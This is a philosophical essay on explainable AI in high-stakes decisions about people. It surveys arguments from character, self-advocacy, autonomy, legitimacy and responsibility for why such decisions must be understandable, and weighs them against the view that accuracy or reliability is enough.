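# Can explainable AI give people the understanding that morally significant decisions require?

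## Opaque decisions, explanations and understanding

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is research that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. Much of the interest in it comes from the way organisations now make decisions about people. They often use a model, which is a mathematical procedure that a computer has fitted to past data, to help decide who gets a job, a loan, a treatment or bail. Suppose a woman applies for a job as a project manager. The company's software scores her application by comparing it with the records of people the company hired before. The recruiter sees the applicants ranked by score, finds her well below the cutoff and rejects her. When she asks why, the only information he can find on his screen is her score.

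### Three people, three sets of questions

At least three people could use a better answer than that, and they would not all want the same one. The developer who built the model wants to know whether it works as intended and where it goes wrong. *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (Preece, Harborne and colleagues, 2018) says that developers want explanations for quality assurance, so that they can test, debug and strengthen what they have built. Technical material that would mean nothing to the applicant may serve developers very well.

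The recruiter has to decide whether to follow the score. *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, Mantel and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this difficulty with a story about a manager, Herbert, and an applicant, April. After reading the applications himself, Herbert ranks April among the best three because she has good grades, relevant experience and a useful foreign language. The software leaves her off its shortlist. It may have found a pattern that Herbert missed, such as that people with April's combination of strengths soon leave for better jobs, or it may have marked her down because she is a Black woman. Herbert cannot tell which, so whatever he decides will be arbitrary. He needs the reasons for the score in a form he can compare with his own reasons for favouring her.

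According to Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, applicants may merely be curious about a decision, but they may also want to challenge it or get a different result next time. The organisation does not always share that interest. A lender, for example, may worry that applicants who know how the scoring works will learn to game it.

The three roles that matter most here are developer, decision-maker and affected person, though roles in real organisations are less clear-cut. Tomsett and colleagues count six, including the auditors who examine a system and the people whose data was used to train it. In their loan example, the employee who talks to the customer only passes on a decision whose rules senior staff have set, so it can be hard to identify the decision-maker. In medicine, the patient may be both decision-maker and affected person, since she has the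 final say on her own treatment.

The literature often blurs these roles by calling everybody a "user". *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019) defines the end user as whoever consumes a model's output or makes a decision with it. Preece and colleagues use the example of an insurance company, where they count the employee who operates the tool, the company's director and the clients as users. Khalili (2023), in *Against the opacity, and for a qualitative understanding, of artificially intelligent technologies*, treats job applicants as users too, although an applicant may never touch the software. Calling both recruiters and applicants "users" hides a difference in power, because only the recruiter can disregard the score. When someone reports that an explanation helped "users", it is worth checking which group they mean.

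### What makes a system opaque

People often call a model like the company's a black box, or opaque. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity and AI*, starts from a definition by the philosopher Paul Humphreys: a process is opaque to a person at a given time if she does not then know "all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process". Opacity is therefore a relation between a system and a person, and the same model can be opaque to the applicant but clear to its developer. Taken strictly, the definition makes nearly everything opaque to nearly everyone, including human decisions, so Müller asks only for justification "to an extent". A more modest definition is enough here: a system is opaque when the people who need to understand its decisions cannot do so.

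The usual explanation of why these decisions are opaque goes back to the researcher Jenna Burrell, who in 2016 distinguished three sources of opacity: secrecy, lack of expertise and complexity. *Data over dialogue* (2025) labels them intentional concealment, technical illiteracy and cognitive mismatch.

Secrecy is the simplest source of opacity. The owner of a model may keep it as a trade secret, or a bank may tell a customer that "the system has decided" when it could find out the grounds for the decision. Müller calls this shallow opacity and regards it as a matter of power more than of technology. Disclosure would remove it, at least for people who can read what the owner discloses. Lack of expertise is another source of opacity, since most applicants can't read code and would need someone to explain the material in ordinary language.

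Complexity is harder to deal with because even experts struggle with it. In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, Fleisher (2022) explains why, using the example of a deep neural network. The network consists of layers of small units, each of which multiplies the numbers it receives by the weights of its connections, adds up the results and sends a signal on if the total passes a threshold. Each step is simple, but a large network can have hundreds of billions of connections. Their weights are set by a training procedure rather than by hand, and the procedure adjusts them whenever the network makes a mistake on its examples. The developer can therefore know how every unit works and how the training went, and still be unable to tell what a particular unit contributes or which feature of the world it tracks.

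Time pressure adds to the problem. Wood and Rebera (2026) point out in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* that developers may retrain a model within weeks or months, before anyone has finished a full review of the old version. They distinguish systems that are opaque in practice, because people lack the time or skill to examine them, from systems that are opaque in principle, because no human being is in a position to understand them. Müller has a similar category, deep opacity, which no expert could remove even with their best efforts. We can't tell from these definitions alone whether a given hiring model is opaque in principle. Some small models are not opaque in either sense, because a person can read them.

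### Simple models, and explanations after the fact

One possible solution is to use an interpretable model from the start. Such a model is simple enough for a person to follow directly, like a short scorecard that awards points for experience and qualifications. The recruiter could add up the applicant's points himself and show her where she lost them.

The other way is to keep the complex model and add a post hoc explanation, an account of its output produced afterwards by a separate method. Fleisher's main case is a well-known method called LIME. Roughly, LIME would make many copies of the rejected application, alter some entries in each, and have the complex model score every copy. It would then fit a simple weighted sum to those scores, prioritising a close fit for the copies most similar to the original. The sum approximates the complex model for applications close to the original, and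 its weights indicate which entries mattered.

But the sum is a different calculation from the model it approximates. It may reproduce most of the model's scores but miss some, and it may reach the right scores in a different way. Faithfulness, meaning how accurately an explanation describes what the system did, is therefore important. An interpretable model needs no such approximation, and *Transparent AI* (2025) advises developers to prefer interpretable models whenever performance allows. People disagree about how often it does. Fleisher cites the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that simple models are about as accurate as complex ones for many purposes, but also reports that many developers see a clear advantage for neural networks in tasks such as image recognition and translation.

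Explanations of single decisions mostly come in two forms. A feature attribution gives each input, such as a job applicant's degree or her two years out of work, a share of the credit or blame for the output. A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the inputs that would have changed the decision, as when an insurer tells a driver that she would have qualified for the cheapest rate if she had driven less at night.

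### Information, reasons, justification and understanding

Suppose the recruiter now has such a method and writes to the applicant again. He could send her any of several things, which discussions of XAI tend not to distinguish.

He might send her information such as a figure for how uncertain the model was about her case, an example from *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026). The figure does not explain the score, but it may help her argue for overturning the decision.

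He might instead give her a reason, such as the gap in her employment. Philosophers distinguish normative reasons, which count in favour of an action, from motivating reasons, which are the considerations that lead someone to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) illustrates the distinction with a finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce obesity among children, which is a normative reason to introduce it. If the minister acts because of this, it is also her motivating reason. A corrupt minister might introduce the same tax because it will profit her husband's low-sugar drinks company. Her husband's profit is then her motivating reason, but it does not count in favour of the tax, which may still be good policy.

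A model has no motives, but Baum and colleagues deliberately stretch the term "motivating reason" to cover any information that played a certain role in producing the output, without supposing that the software reasons in any richer sense. In this sense, the employment gap may well be the model's motivating reason for the low score. Looking inside the model can't show whether a gap is a normative reason for turning down a project manager. Other facts may explain the score without being considerations for or against her. For example, the company may have trained the model on records from years in which it hardly ever hired anyone with a gap.

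According to *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a justification explains why a decision is good and need not describe how anyone reached it. The recruiter could therefore truthfully tell the applicant that she lacks a certificate the post requires, even though the model marked her down for the gap. For Fleisher, this would not fulfil the company's obligation to her, because the moral reasons it offers for her treatment must be the ones that drove the decision, and she must be in a position to understand them.

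Writers also disagree about what a justification is supposed to justify. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) reports a definition on which a justification explains why anyone should believe the prediction. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) adopts one from Tajouri and colleagues, on which a justification gives reasons that make the decision acceptable. In hiring, a company can have the first kind of justification without the second. It might have excellent evidence that people with gaps in their work history leave sooner, and so be right to believe the score, but it might still be unfair to reject a woman because she spent two years looking after a sick parent. Müller observes that when a rejected person asks why, she wants a justification in terms of reasons and not only an account of causes. Evidence that the model predicts well gives her at most part of that justification.

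Unlike all of these, understanding is something that a person has. The recruiter can send the applicant information, reasons and a justification in one email, and she may still understand nothing. Tomsett and colleagues use "explanation" for what the system provides and "interpretation" for the understanding that somebody gains from it. On Fleisher's account, a person understands why something happened if she accepts an explanation of it and can use the information it gives about what depends on what. Understanding in this sense comes in degrees, and it differs from the feeling of having understood. An applicant who has read that her employment gap lowered her score can repeat the sentence, but she understands more if she can work out whether a shorter gap would have helped, or whether applying again next month would be a waste of time.

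Even then she may lack moral understanding, which is a grasp of why something is right or wrong and how that bears on what to do. She would have this if she also saw why counting those two years against her was unfair, assuming it was, and what the recruiter should do about it now.

### Which decisions, and how much understanding

Whether a technology calls for this much understanding depends much more on how it is used than on the technique behind it. Most people have no idea how an LED screen works and, as Khalili says, they can use one for perfectly acceptable purposes. The screen does not help anyone decide about another person's life. Leslie (2019), in *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety*, a guide for the British public sector, makes a similar distinction. A spam filter raises fewer ethical problems than a model that looks for cancer in blood samples, and image recognition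 raises fewer when it sorts the post than when the police use it on faces.

A decision is morally significant if it greatly affects someone's life or can wrong them, and it often does both. Decisions about hiring, lending, medical treatment and bail all qualify, but restaurant recommendations rarely if ever do. Some cases fall in between, and the demand for justification seems to vary accordingly. Müller notes that it is strict and formal in courts and relaxed in much of ordinary life.

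Requiring people to follow the computation would be hopeless, even for the gravest decisions. Khalili proposes that they need only a qualitative understanding, adapting a criterion that the philosopher Henk de Regt devised for scientific theories. A person understands a decision qualitatively when she grasps which factors mattered, what follows from them and how they bear on what is right, without doing the calculation. The applicant would not need to know any of the model's weights. She would understand the decision qualitatively if she knew that the gap had counted heavily and that her experience had not made up for it, could tell that the same software would probably turn her down again, and could judge whether two years of caring for a parent should count against a project manager at all.

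This leaves two questions. The first is whether the people involved need such understanding, or whether a model shown to be accurate and fair would be enough. The second is whether any explanation can give them that understanding, since an explanation may be easy to follow but false of the model, or accurate but impossible to follow. If people don't need the understanding, a misleading explanation is a minor problem that the company could solve by offering none. If they do need it, and no explanation of a particular model can provide it, the company should not use that model to choose its staff, however accurate its predictions are.

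## Arguments that decisions about people's lives must be understandable

Rejected applicants usually want to know why. That does not show that anyone owes them an explanation, but philosophers have offered several reasons to think someone does. The most unusual comes from Khalili, who thinks that living with decisions nobody can explain makes people morally worse. Others base their arguments on what people could do with an explanation, or on what those who hold power over them must be able to say.

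### Character

Khalili's argument has two premises:

1. Opaque AI systems suit users who do not care about understanding the decisions, made with those systems, that influence their lives.
2. People who do not care about understanding such decisions do not realise their moral capacity.

He concludes that opaque systems suit users who do not realise their moral capacity, and that they are therefore inappropriate for anyone who prioritises realising it.

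Khalili draws on the philosopher of technology Hans Radder to argue that opaque software works best among people who don't ask for reasons. For Radder, a technology is a system that people have made for a purpose and that works reliably at different times and places. It can work reliably only if the people around it cooperate, as a railway needs people to keep off the tracks. Khalili reasons that because nobody can explain opaque software's decisions, a user who insists on an explanation before going along with them gets in the way. He also draws on *Discipline and Punish*, in which Michel Foucault argued that institutions and objects, such as the prison design known as the Panopticon, shape the people who live with them. Khalili thinks efficient opaque systems similarly produce people who willingly hand their reasoning over to machines.

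The claim about moral capacity rests on Shannon Vallor's account of the virtues that people need to live well with new technologies. One of these is "moral perspective", which includes a reliable disposition to "understand moral phenomena as meaningful parts of a moral whole". Khalili argues that someone who doesn't care about the reasons for decisions will overlook the morally relevant factors in them, and so lacks this virtue. Without it, he says, she cannot properly practise justice, honesty, care or civility either.

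Even if both premises are true, it does not follow that opaque systems are unsuitable for people who do care. A ground-floor flat suits someone who cannot climb stairs, but it may suit an athlete just as well. Khalili needs the stronger claim that opaque systems suit only the indifferent. Radder's point partly supports this claim, but a technology requires people to behave in certain ways, whatever their attitude. The applicant for the project manager's job cares why the company rejected her. She asks, the recruiter has no explanation to give her, and the software scores the next applicant as before. She could disturb the system only by withholding her application until someone answered her, which few people who need a job can do. A recruiter who refused to act on unexplained scores would disturb it, so the argument is more convincing in his case.

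A person can also not care to understand a decision without being morally insensitive. Few people would think worse of a patient who asks her doctor to choose the drug and spare her the details, even though the decision affects her life. Khalili could reply that the patient is trusting someone who does understand the decision. But then it would be enough for someone in the process to understand it, even if the person it affects does not.

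Khalili assumes the change of character more than he shows it. Vallor has argued that the space in which people give and ask for moral reasons is shrinking as algorithms spread. Khalili goes further and says that the people in that space become less morally sensitive, but he offers no evidence beyond Foucault's general thesis. His closing example, from an episode of the television series *Black Mirror*, points the other way. Amy and Frank use a dating system that pairs people up and sets an expiry date for each relationship. When they ask about its decisions, it tells them only that everything happens for a reason. They still care about reasons but, as Khalili acknowledges, have lost the opportunity to use an ability they still possess. He can therefore argue more modestly, without any claim about character, that people who want to understand decisions about their lives cannot do so when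 the system is opaque, and that exercising this capacity matters morally. He may still be right that years of working with unexplained scores would make a recruiter less curious, but finding out would require a study of recruiters.

Khalili objects to opaque systems only when they are used in decisions that matter morally. His examples include university admissions, medical diagnosis and facial recognition for surveillance. He also discusses a plan by Iran's science ministry to use AI in recruiting university staff, which an official said would prevent arbitrary judgements. Khalili doubts this because AI can reinforce bias, and he says applicants need to know the criteria to assess whether the process is fair.

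Khalili ties the value of explanations to their use, so he disagrees with Nathan Colaner, who holds that they can be valuable in themselves. According to Khalili, Colaner thinks unexplainable systems are dehumanising because they threaten people's participation in decisions, their knowledge of how AI influences them, and their chance to fulfil themselves by deciding. Khalili objects that an explanation used in a terrorist attack is not good merely because it helps the terrorists to participate or fulfil themselves. But Colaner could agree that the explanation is bad on the whole and still maintain that it has some value, which the deaths far outweigh. Knowledge of chemistry, for example, may be worth having for its own sake even though a poisoner can use it. The dispute matters in practice because, if explanations are valuable only for what they bring about, a company may leave them out whenever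 something else would achieve the same results equally well. Critics of the arguments below often say that something else would.

### Acting on an explanation

In 2009 Washington, D.C. introduced a model called IMPACT to identify poorly performing teachers, and the city used its results to help decide whom to fire. The model was complex and proprietary, and the fired teachers could find nobody to explain why they had lost their jobs. Sarah Bax, a maths teacher whose colleagues were among those fired, asked how anyone could justify evaluating people by a measure they could not explain. Vredenburgh (2022) begins *The Right to Explanation* with her question.

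Vredenburgh compares people in this position with Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*, who is executed without ever learning the charge against him or the rules of the court, so he can neither follow the rules nor contest the verdict. In her terms, he lacks informed self-advocacy, the ability to represent one's interests to decision-makers and pursue them within an institution. This includes planning around the rules, getting mistakes and unfairness corrected, and having a say in what the rules are. She argues that people need this ability wherever an institution has authority over them and they cannot reasonably avoid it. They have a right to explanations if these are necessary to protect their interest in self-advocacy and the burden of providing them is tolerable.

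Vredenburgh uses the case of Kyle Behm to argue that evidence of wrongdoing protects people less well than an explanation of the decision does. In 2012 and 2013 Behm applied for a number of low-skilled service jobs for which he was qualified, and got none of them. All the applications involved a personality test, and a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest grade. He had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder about eighteen months before. This evidence was enough for his father, a retired lawyer, to file a complaint of discrimination with the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, but most people in Behm's place would not have known that they had anything to complain about. Similarly, a woman may learn that an employer rejected her because of her credit score, but she also needs to know why the employer uses the score. Unless someone tells her that the employer treats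 it as a sign of trustworthiness, she can't object that it is a poor one.

Vredenburgh thinks decision-makers owe people a high-level account of the rules and the main reasons for them, along with general facts about what brings about the outcomes the rules reward, such as what makes borrowers likely to repay. They do not usually owe an account of how the software arrived at a particular score. She thinks the general rule is often enough to expose a mistake. The Australian government, for example, used an algorithm that looked for welfare overpayments by spreading each person's yearly income evenly over the year. A fruit picker who earned everything in the summer would appear to have had an income in the winter, when she was rightly claiming benefits, and could receive a demand for money she did not owe. Once she knew the method, she could see the error without any details of how the algorithm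 had handled her own case. For people who could not work this out alone, Vredenburgh wants free expert help, like that of the caseworkers whom welfare claimants in Indiana could once call to find out which signature they had forgotten.

She requires even less explanation for decisions about jobs. When the stakes are high and a decision distributes harms or entitlements, she would rule out procedures that give people no chance to understand how to comply with the rules. When a decision distributes benefits, she accepts more abstract explanations, provided that the competitors are equally well placed. She points out that US law requires lenders to explain every refusal of credit, while employers have to justify their hiring practices only when there is evidence of discrimination. She defends this difference by arguing that a single job application matters less. On this view, the company might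 owe our applicant its general criteria but not an explanation of her own rejection.

Cordasco and Véliz, writing in the *Journal of Business Ethics*, argue that the interest in self-advocacy cannot by itself support a general right to explanation. An explanation helps people stand up for themselves only if it is true and can be independently checked. For many decisions, however, nobody can set the criteria in advance, because discovering them is part of making the decision well. Choosing a project manager looks like a decision of this kind. Requiring full, checkable explanations in such cases would make organisations' decisions worse. Cordasco and Véliz accept that organisations sometimes owe such explanations anyway, on grounds of legality, fairness or trust. Vredenburgh can reply that she asks only for approximate rules, but an approximate rule may be false in a particular applicant's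 case, and then it won't help that applicant either.

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) make a broader objection in *No right to an explanation*. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would catch an unjustified decision, but they think such cases are too rare and scattered to ground a right. Behm's story does not settle the matter, because he managed to complain without an explanation, and we cannot infer from his story how many people in his position never complained.

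Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, argues that opacity would be a problem even if the decisions were excellent. He imagines GOV-1, an algorithm that handles all applications for government jobs. It picks better candidates than any committee or rival program, people trust it, and anyone it rejects can ask for a second opinion from a different system. But nobody knows how it weighs the answers to its questionnaire. A student who hopes for a government job can't tell whether to aim for higher grades or a place on an exchange programme, or whether it was a mistake to give up her role in the student union for an extra maths course. She also can't sensibly weigh this career against starting a family or learning the sitar. Even if GOV-1 is perfectly fair to her, she can't plan her life around it, which Vaassen counts as a loss of autonomy.

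The information that would restore the student's autonomy is fairly simple. On Vaassen's account, a factor explains a decision if changing it, while leaving the other causes alone, is accompanied by a change in the decision or its probability. The student needs to know the patterns that hold for most people, for instance that candidates hardly ever succeed without a degree. She doesn't need to know that a Twitter handle without numerals raises the chances of one tiny group of applicants by 0.02 per cent. Researchers can look for such patterns by comparing inputs with outputs, without examining the algorithm's inner workings. Vaassen admits that it is an open question whether these methods reliably find the true causes. He also notes that the change the algorithm treats as smallest may not be the easiest for a given person, since some people would find it easier to get a better-paid job than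 to move house.

The GOV-1 example is persuasive in large part because GOV-1 is the only way into government work. Someone who can apply to twenty employers with twenty different programs can make reasonable plans without knowing how any of them works. Vaassen accepts that human committees can threaten autonomy in the same way, but people have always planned their careers around committees whose preferences they could only guess. The rejected project manager also cares whether the company was right to count the two years she spent looking after a parent against her, and Vaassen's argument leaves this out. She cannot undo those years, but learning that they counted against her would help her decide where to apply next, whether or not the company was right to count them.

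### Power and public reasons

An explanation can also matter to people who have no decision of their own to contest. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, argues that those who use AI to govern owe explanations primarily to the whole political community. He defines governing as setting and enforcing the norms by which an institution works, which social media companies do as well as states. He considers power over others suspect because it threatens individual freedom, equality and collective self-determination. To be acceptable, it must serve good ends, follow proper procedures and be held by someone with a right to it.

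If citizens cannot find out whether the powerful meet these standards, they cannot enforce them. Lazar makes the stronger claim that the powerful then do not meet the standards at all. Suppose a town has a computer choose a hundred litter constables in secret and keeps no record of the choice. A stranger tells you that she is a constable and orders you to pick up litter you did not drop. She is telling the truth, but you cannot verify this, and Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give her authority over you.

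Lazar therefore proposes a publicity requirement: any reasonably competent citizen must be able to determine that those who govern are doing so legitimately and with proper authority. To meet it, those who govern will mostly have to explain whole systems, and only sometimes single decisions. Citizens need to know what rules a system applies, what data its developers used, whether it treats like cases alike, whether a trivial change in the input would have reversed the result, and who authorised its use. Lazar again uses the Australian welfare algorithm, Robodebt, as an example of failure. He reports that, according to evidence in a class action against the government, its averaging rule had been deemed unconstitutional in the 1990s. Citizens could discover a fault like that without a technical account of any model. The argument applies much less to an ordinary employer. A company that scores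 applicants for one post has power over them, but it hardly governs the public, and Lazar's standards are strictest for those who do.

Jocelyn Maclure starts from a related idea, John Rawls's notion of public reason, which holds roughly that people who exercise political power must be able to justify it by reasons that citizens with different outlooks could accept. Da Silva (2023), in *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, sets out Maclure's argument in order to criticise it. Maclure wants the law to make organisations show that they can explain and justify any algorithmic decision that affects people's wellbeing, rights or opportunities. A common objection is that human minds are opaque too. Maclure answers that this considers only individual minds. We may not understand how a judge's brain works, but court proceedings and administrative reviews bring out reasons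 for the judgement, and no comparable institutions exist for AI that nobody can explain.

Da Silva uses this answer against Maclure, because medicine has such institutions. Before a new tool reaches patients, it may have to pass ethics review, clinical trials, a review of its safety and efficacy, and an assessment of whether a public health system should pay for it. Doctors who use it must then follow professional standards. All these institutions can justify using a tool without knowing how it works, as they do with drugs. Doctors have long prescribed lithium, for example, without understanding precisely how it helps. Da Silva imagines an AI tool that performs well on diverse populations and keeps performing well on new data, although a feature attribution method gives a strange account of which inputs it relies on. He would investigate the strange result but leave the tool on the market.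 He concludes that public reason requires good reasons for permitting a tool, and that these need not include an explanation of its outputs.

This is a strong reply for the lower-risk medical tools that Da Silva most wants to defend. It is weaker for bail and hiring, where it is much harder to test whether the decisions are good. As Lazar points out, when a judge keeps a defendant in jail because of a prediction, nobody will ever know what he would have done if released. Similarly, a company usually doesn't learn how the people it rejected would have done the job. Lazar adds that doctors and patients generally want the same thing, which gives patients a reason for trust that people often lack when a company or a public agency decides about them.

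### What the person deciding must know

Other arguments start from the recruiter's duties. Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023), in *What we owe to decision-subjects*, argue that people who make high-stakes decisions about others, such as whether to grant a loan or parole, owe them consideration. This involves duties about evidence and about how to act on it. On evidence, they discuss accuracy, the failure to use available evidence, and the use of morally inadmissible evidence. Using automated systems sometimes violates duties of consideration, and when it does, this weighs heavily against using an opaque one. For instance, a recruiter who relies only on a score may not know whether the software ignored an applicant's best reference or counted her pregnancy against her.

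Critics can accuse such arguments of a double standard, a charge Grant and colleagues address, since human decision-makers also ignore good evidence and use bad evidence, often without realising it. A different difficulty arises in deriving a right to explanation from their view, because a decision-maker can consider a person properly without telling her anything. If the recruiter used a scorecard he understood and took care over the evidence that went into it, the company might have given the applicant all the consideration it owed her before she asked any questions.

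Brand and Nannini (2023), in *Does Explainable AI Have Moral Value?*, argue that a decision-maker's understanding matters because moral duties are reciprocal. In their example, a small business owner asks a bank for a loan and demands that it judge her application on its merits. Following the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, they hold that the bank employee has to respect this demand only if the owner accepts that it would bind her too if they changed places. Two people can imagine changing places, but software cannot become a loan applicant in the way a person can, and it lacks a person's vulnerability. If the employee approves the software's recommendation without knowing the reasons for it, he acts as an instrument of the system, and the only reason he could give the owner is that the AI recommended it. With an explanation, he can examine the grounds for the recommendation and either adopt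 them as his own or reject them.

This makes reliance on a system sound more mindless than it has to be. An employee who knows that a credit score has predicted repayment well for years has a reason to follow it, just as doctors have a reason to trust a blood test whose chemistry they have forgotten. But his reason concerns the score's record, not the owner or her business, so he still could not discuss with her whether she deserved a different answer. Brand and Nannini consider this a significant loss, though people who think accuracy is enough will not. They concede that an explanation helps only if it is true of the system, and that researchers disagree about whether post hoc methods achieve this.

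The recruiter may also need an explanation to be responsible for what he does. Baum and colleagues imagine that the company in their story leaves hiring entirely to the software, which excludes April because she is a Black woman. There might then be nobody to blame, because no person excluded her. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. The people who built or bought the software might be indirectly responsible, but perhaps none of them could have foreseen what it would do. Baum and colleagues would often close the gap by having a person decide, partly because someone who can expect blame has an incentive to be careful.

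Responsibility also depends on what a person knows, so putting Herbert in charge isn't enough. If he follows an unexplained recommendation, he may be responsible for rejecting April but not for discriminating against her. Baum and colleagues therefore want him to have a "reason explanation", which gives the reasons behind the recommendation.

*Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* denies that XAI methods can provide reason explanations. On one view it discusses, such an explanation shows a decision in a positive light from the decision-maker's perspective, so the decision-maker must have recognisable concerns and beliefs. A black-box model has neither, so the paper recommends treating XAI outputs as causal explanations. Talk of reasons may give people false expectations and possibly lead to over-reliance. Baum and colleagues could accept much of this, since they use the word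 "reason" in a stretched sense, and Herbert might still learn from a causal explanation that April's race had lowered her rank. A harder problem for them is that knowing this does not enable him to act on it. If his employer gives him thirty seconds for each application, or makes him defend every departure from the ranking, an explanation may make him easier to blame for results that he can do little to change.

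### Who has to understand what

These arguments are often cited together in support of "explainability", but they would not all be satisfied by the same explanation.

| What the argument appeals to | Who must understand | What they must understand | How well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character | Users, including applicants | Which factors mattered and whether they should have | Well enough to judge the decision morally |
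| Self-advocacy | Affected people, with expert help | The general rules, the reasons for them and how to satisfy them | Well enough to plan, object or contribute |
| Autonomy | People who may face a decision later | Which changes would reliably alter the result | Well enough to plan |
| Legitimacy | Any reasonably competent citizen | The rules, evidence and authority behind a system | Well enough to tell whether its use is legitimate |
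| Public reason | Affected people and the public | The reasons for algorithmic decisions | Well enough to scrutinise them |
| Consideration | The decision-maker | The evidence and how it bears on the decision | Well enough to take proper account of the person |
| Reciprocity | The decision-maker | The reasons for a recommendation | Well enough to adopt or reject them |
| Responsibility | The decision-maker | The reasons for a recommendation | Well enough to know what following it amounts to |

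Autonomy requires only usable information. A list of what GOV-1 rewards could give the student everything Vaassen wants for her, even if she had no idea whether the list was fair. Some of what Vredenburgh asks for is equally practical, because a person who wants to qualify next time mainly needs to know what works. But to contest a decision, the applicant has to grasp why the company thinks a gap in employment should count and judge whether the company is right, which already takes some moral understanding. Lazar's citizens need similar judgement about a system as a whole, though they may never understand a single decision it produces. Herbert needs it in April's case, because a printout showing that race and gender lowered her score will make him stop only if he sees why they should not have.

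The arguments also differ on whether one person can understand a decision on another's behalf. An applicant who wants to appeal can leave much of the work to one of Vredenburgh's free experts, and the student could follow a careers adviser who knew what GOV-1 rewards. Herbert cannot leave the understanding to a colleague without also handing over the decision. On Khalili's view, the applicant must understand the decision herself too. If an expert works out for her that the company treated her unfairly, she may win her appeal, but the expert will have exercised the capacity that Khalili wants her to realise.

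## The argument that accuracy or justification is enough

Most patients would rather have a drug that works than one their doctor can explain. Similarly, several philosophers think that people affected by decisions made with AI have a claim to good decisions, and that understanding matters only as far as it helps produce them. If they are right, a company that had shown its hiring software to be accurate and fair might owe the rejected project manager nothing more.

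### Treatments that work before anyone understands them

In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London made an influential argument of this kind about medicine, which Buijsman (2026) summarises and then argues against in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*. London thinks that where doctors know little about the causes at work, it is wrong to put explainability ahead of accuracy, because patients will suffer from missed diagnoses and needless tests.

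London makes the same point about aspirin that Da Silva makes about lithium: doctors prescribed it for nearly a century without understanding how it worked. He adds that a plausible explanation can do great harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less aggressive operations because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed this theory was false. London therefore wants developers to test AI systems against current care, and doctors to use each system only for the tasks it has been shown to do well.

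The hardest case for London's view is a neural network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It gave patients with asthma a lower risk than other people, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the extra treatment kept many of them alive. Using these scores to decide who could safely go home would have endangered patients with asthma. Rich Caruana and colleagues, who reported the case, preferred a less accurate model in which they could see how asthma affected the score and correct it. London replies that the network was right about patients who receive the usual care, and that the mistake would be to use it to decide who needs care, since nobody had tested it for that task.

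That is a fair description of the error, but somebody has to notice it first. Testing the network on more patients' records would not have exposed the error, because its predictions for them would have been accurate. People can notice it much more easily when they can see what the model has learned about asthma.

### What a good record justifies

Durán and Jongsma (2021) argue in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* that a doctor may believe the output of a system she cannot follow. On their theory, computational reliabilism, she is justified in believing a result if it comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time. If a program that calculates chemotherapy doses is reliable in this sense, she may believe that the dose it gives is right.

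They list four kinds of evidence for reliability. Developers can compare the program's results with known solutions and experimental data. Developers can also check whether a result reflects the core of the model or one of its simplifications. The program may have a history of success or failure, and experts can judge whether its methods make sense. Meeting this standard takes more than a high test score. Buijsman gives the example of a system that rates people's criminality from photographs of their faces. Even if it did well on a test, it would not count as reliable, because experts have no reason to think that the shape of a face indicates criminality.

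Durán and Jongsma also doubt that a second program can make the first one trustworthy by explaining it. The doctor would need a reason to believe the explanation, and the program that produced it may be opaque too. This is a good objection to taking a post hoc explanation on trust, but it doesn't apply to a short scorecard, which the doctor can read without a second program.

A system that is reliable in one place may also be less reliable in another. Durán and Jongsma note that IBM's cancer adviser, Watson for Oncology, was not equally reliable in New York and Copenhagen. Grote argues in *The Allure of Simplicity* that opacity in medical AI is a problem partly because it can make it harder to ensure that a model will work beyond the data its developers used.

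Critics of explainability often cite Durán and Jongsma, but the two do not think reliability is enough to justify acting. Suppose a reliable system warns that a premature baby is at increased risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics immediately for safety. Others would wait for symptoms, also for safety, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never become ill. Both groups can believe the warning, and its accuracy doesn't settle which is right. Similarly, a recruiter who rightly believes a score must still decide how to act on it.

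*Against Interpretability* (Krishnan, 2020) disputes the widespread belief that AI has an important black box problem. According to Buijsman, Krishnan argues that detecting discrimination does not require an explanation, because auditors can compare how a system treats different groups and developers can then correct it. Audits can even reveal discrimination that explanations of single decisions would hide. If a company told each rejected applicant that an employment gap had counted against them, every explanation might look neutral. Only a comparison of many applications would show that the rule mainly excluded women.

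But an auditor has to decide which groups to compare and needs records of who belongs to them. Employers rarely record which applicants have looked after a sick parent, so an audit could easily miss unfairness to carers. When an audit finds a difference between groups, it may not show the cause, which can affect whether the difference is unfair.

### Whether people are any easier to understand

Another argument develops the objection that Maclure tried to answer, that human minds are opaque too. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets it out in order to reject it:

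1. Opaque AI decision-makers are at least as transparent as human ones.
2. If so, it is a mistake to worry that opaque AI should be more transparent.

Hill attributes the argument to Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*. They point out that people often misjudge their own motives and invent respectable reasons afterwards. One researcher they quote says human credit checkers rely heavily on the first few seconds and on how much they like the applicant, so a well-dressed young person has a better chance of a loan than an unshaven one. A loan officer who decided this way might sincerely say he was worried about the applicant's income.

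Yet Zerilli and colleagues support a right to explanation. They object to demands for the inner workings of software because nobody makes such demands of a human brain. People usually explain even important choices in a few sentences, by naming the decisive factor and saying why it mattered, and they think explanations of software should take a similar form. Their argument is against requiring people to follow the computation, and Khalili does not require that either. A few sentences about the decisive factor, if they were true, would provide much of the qualitative understanding he wants.

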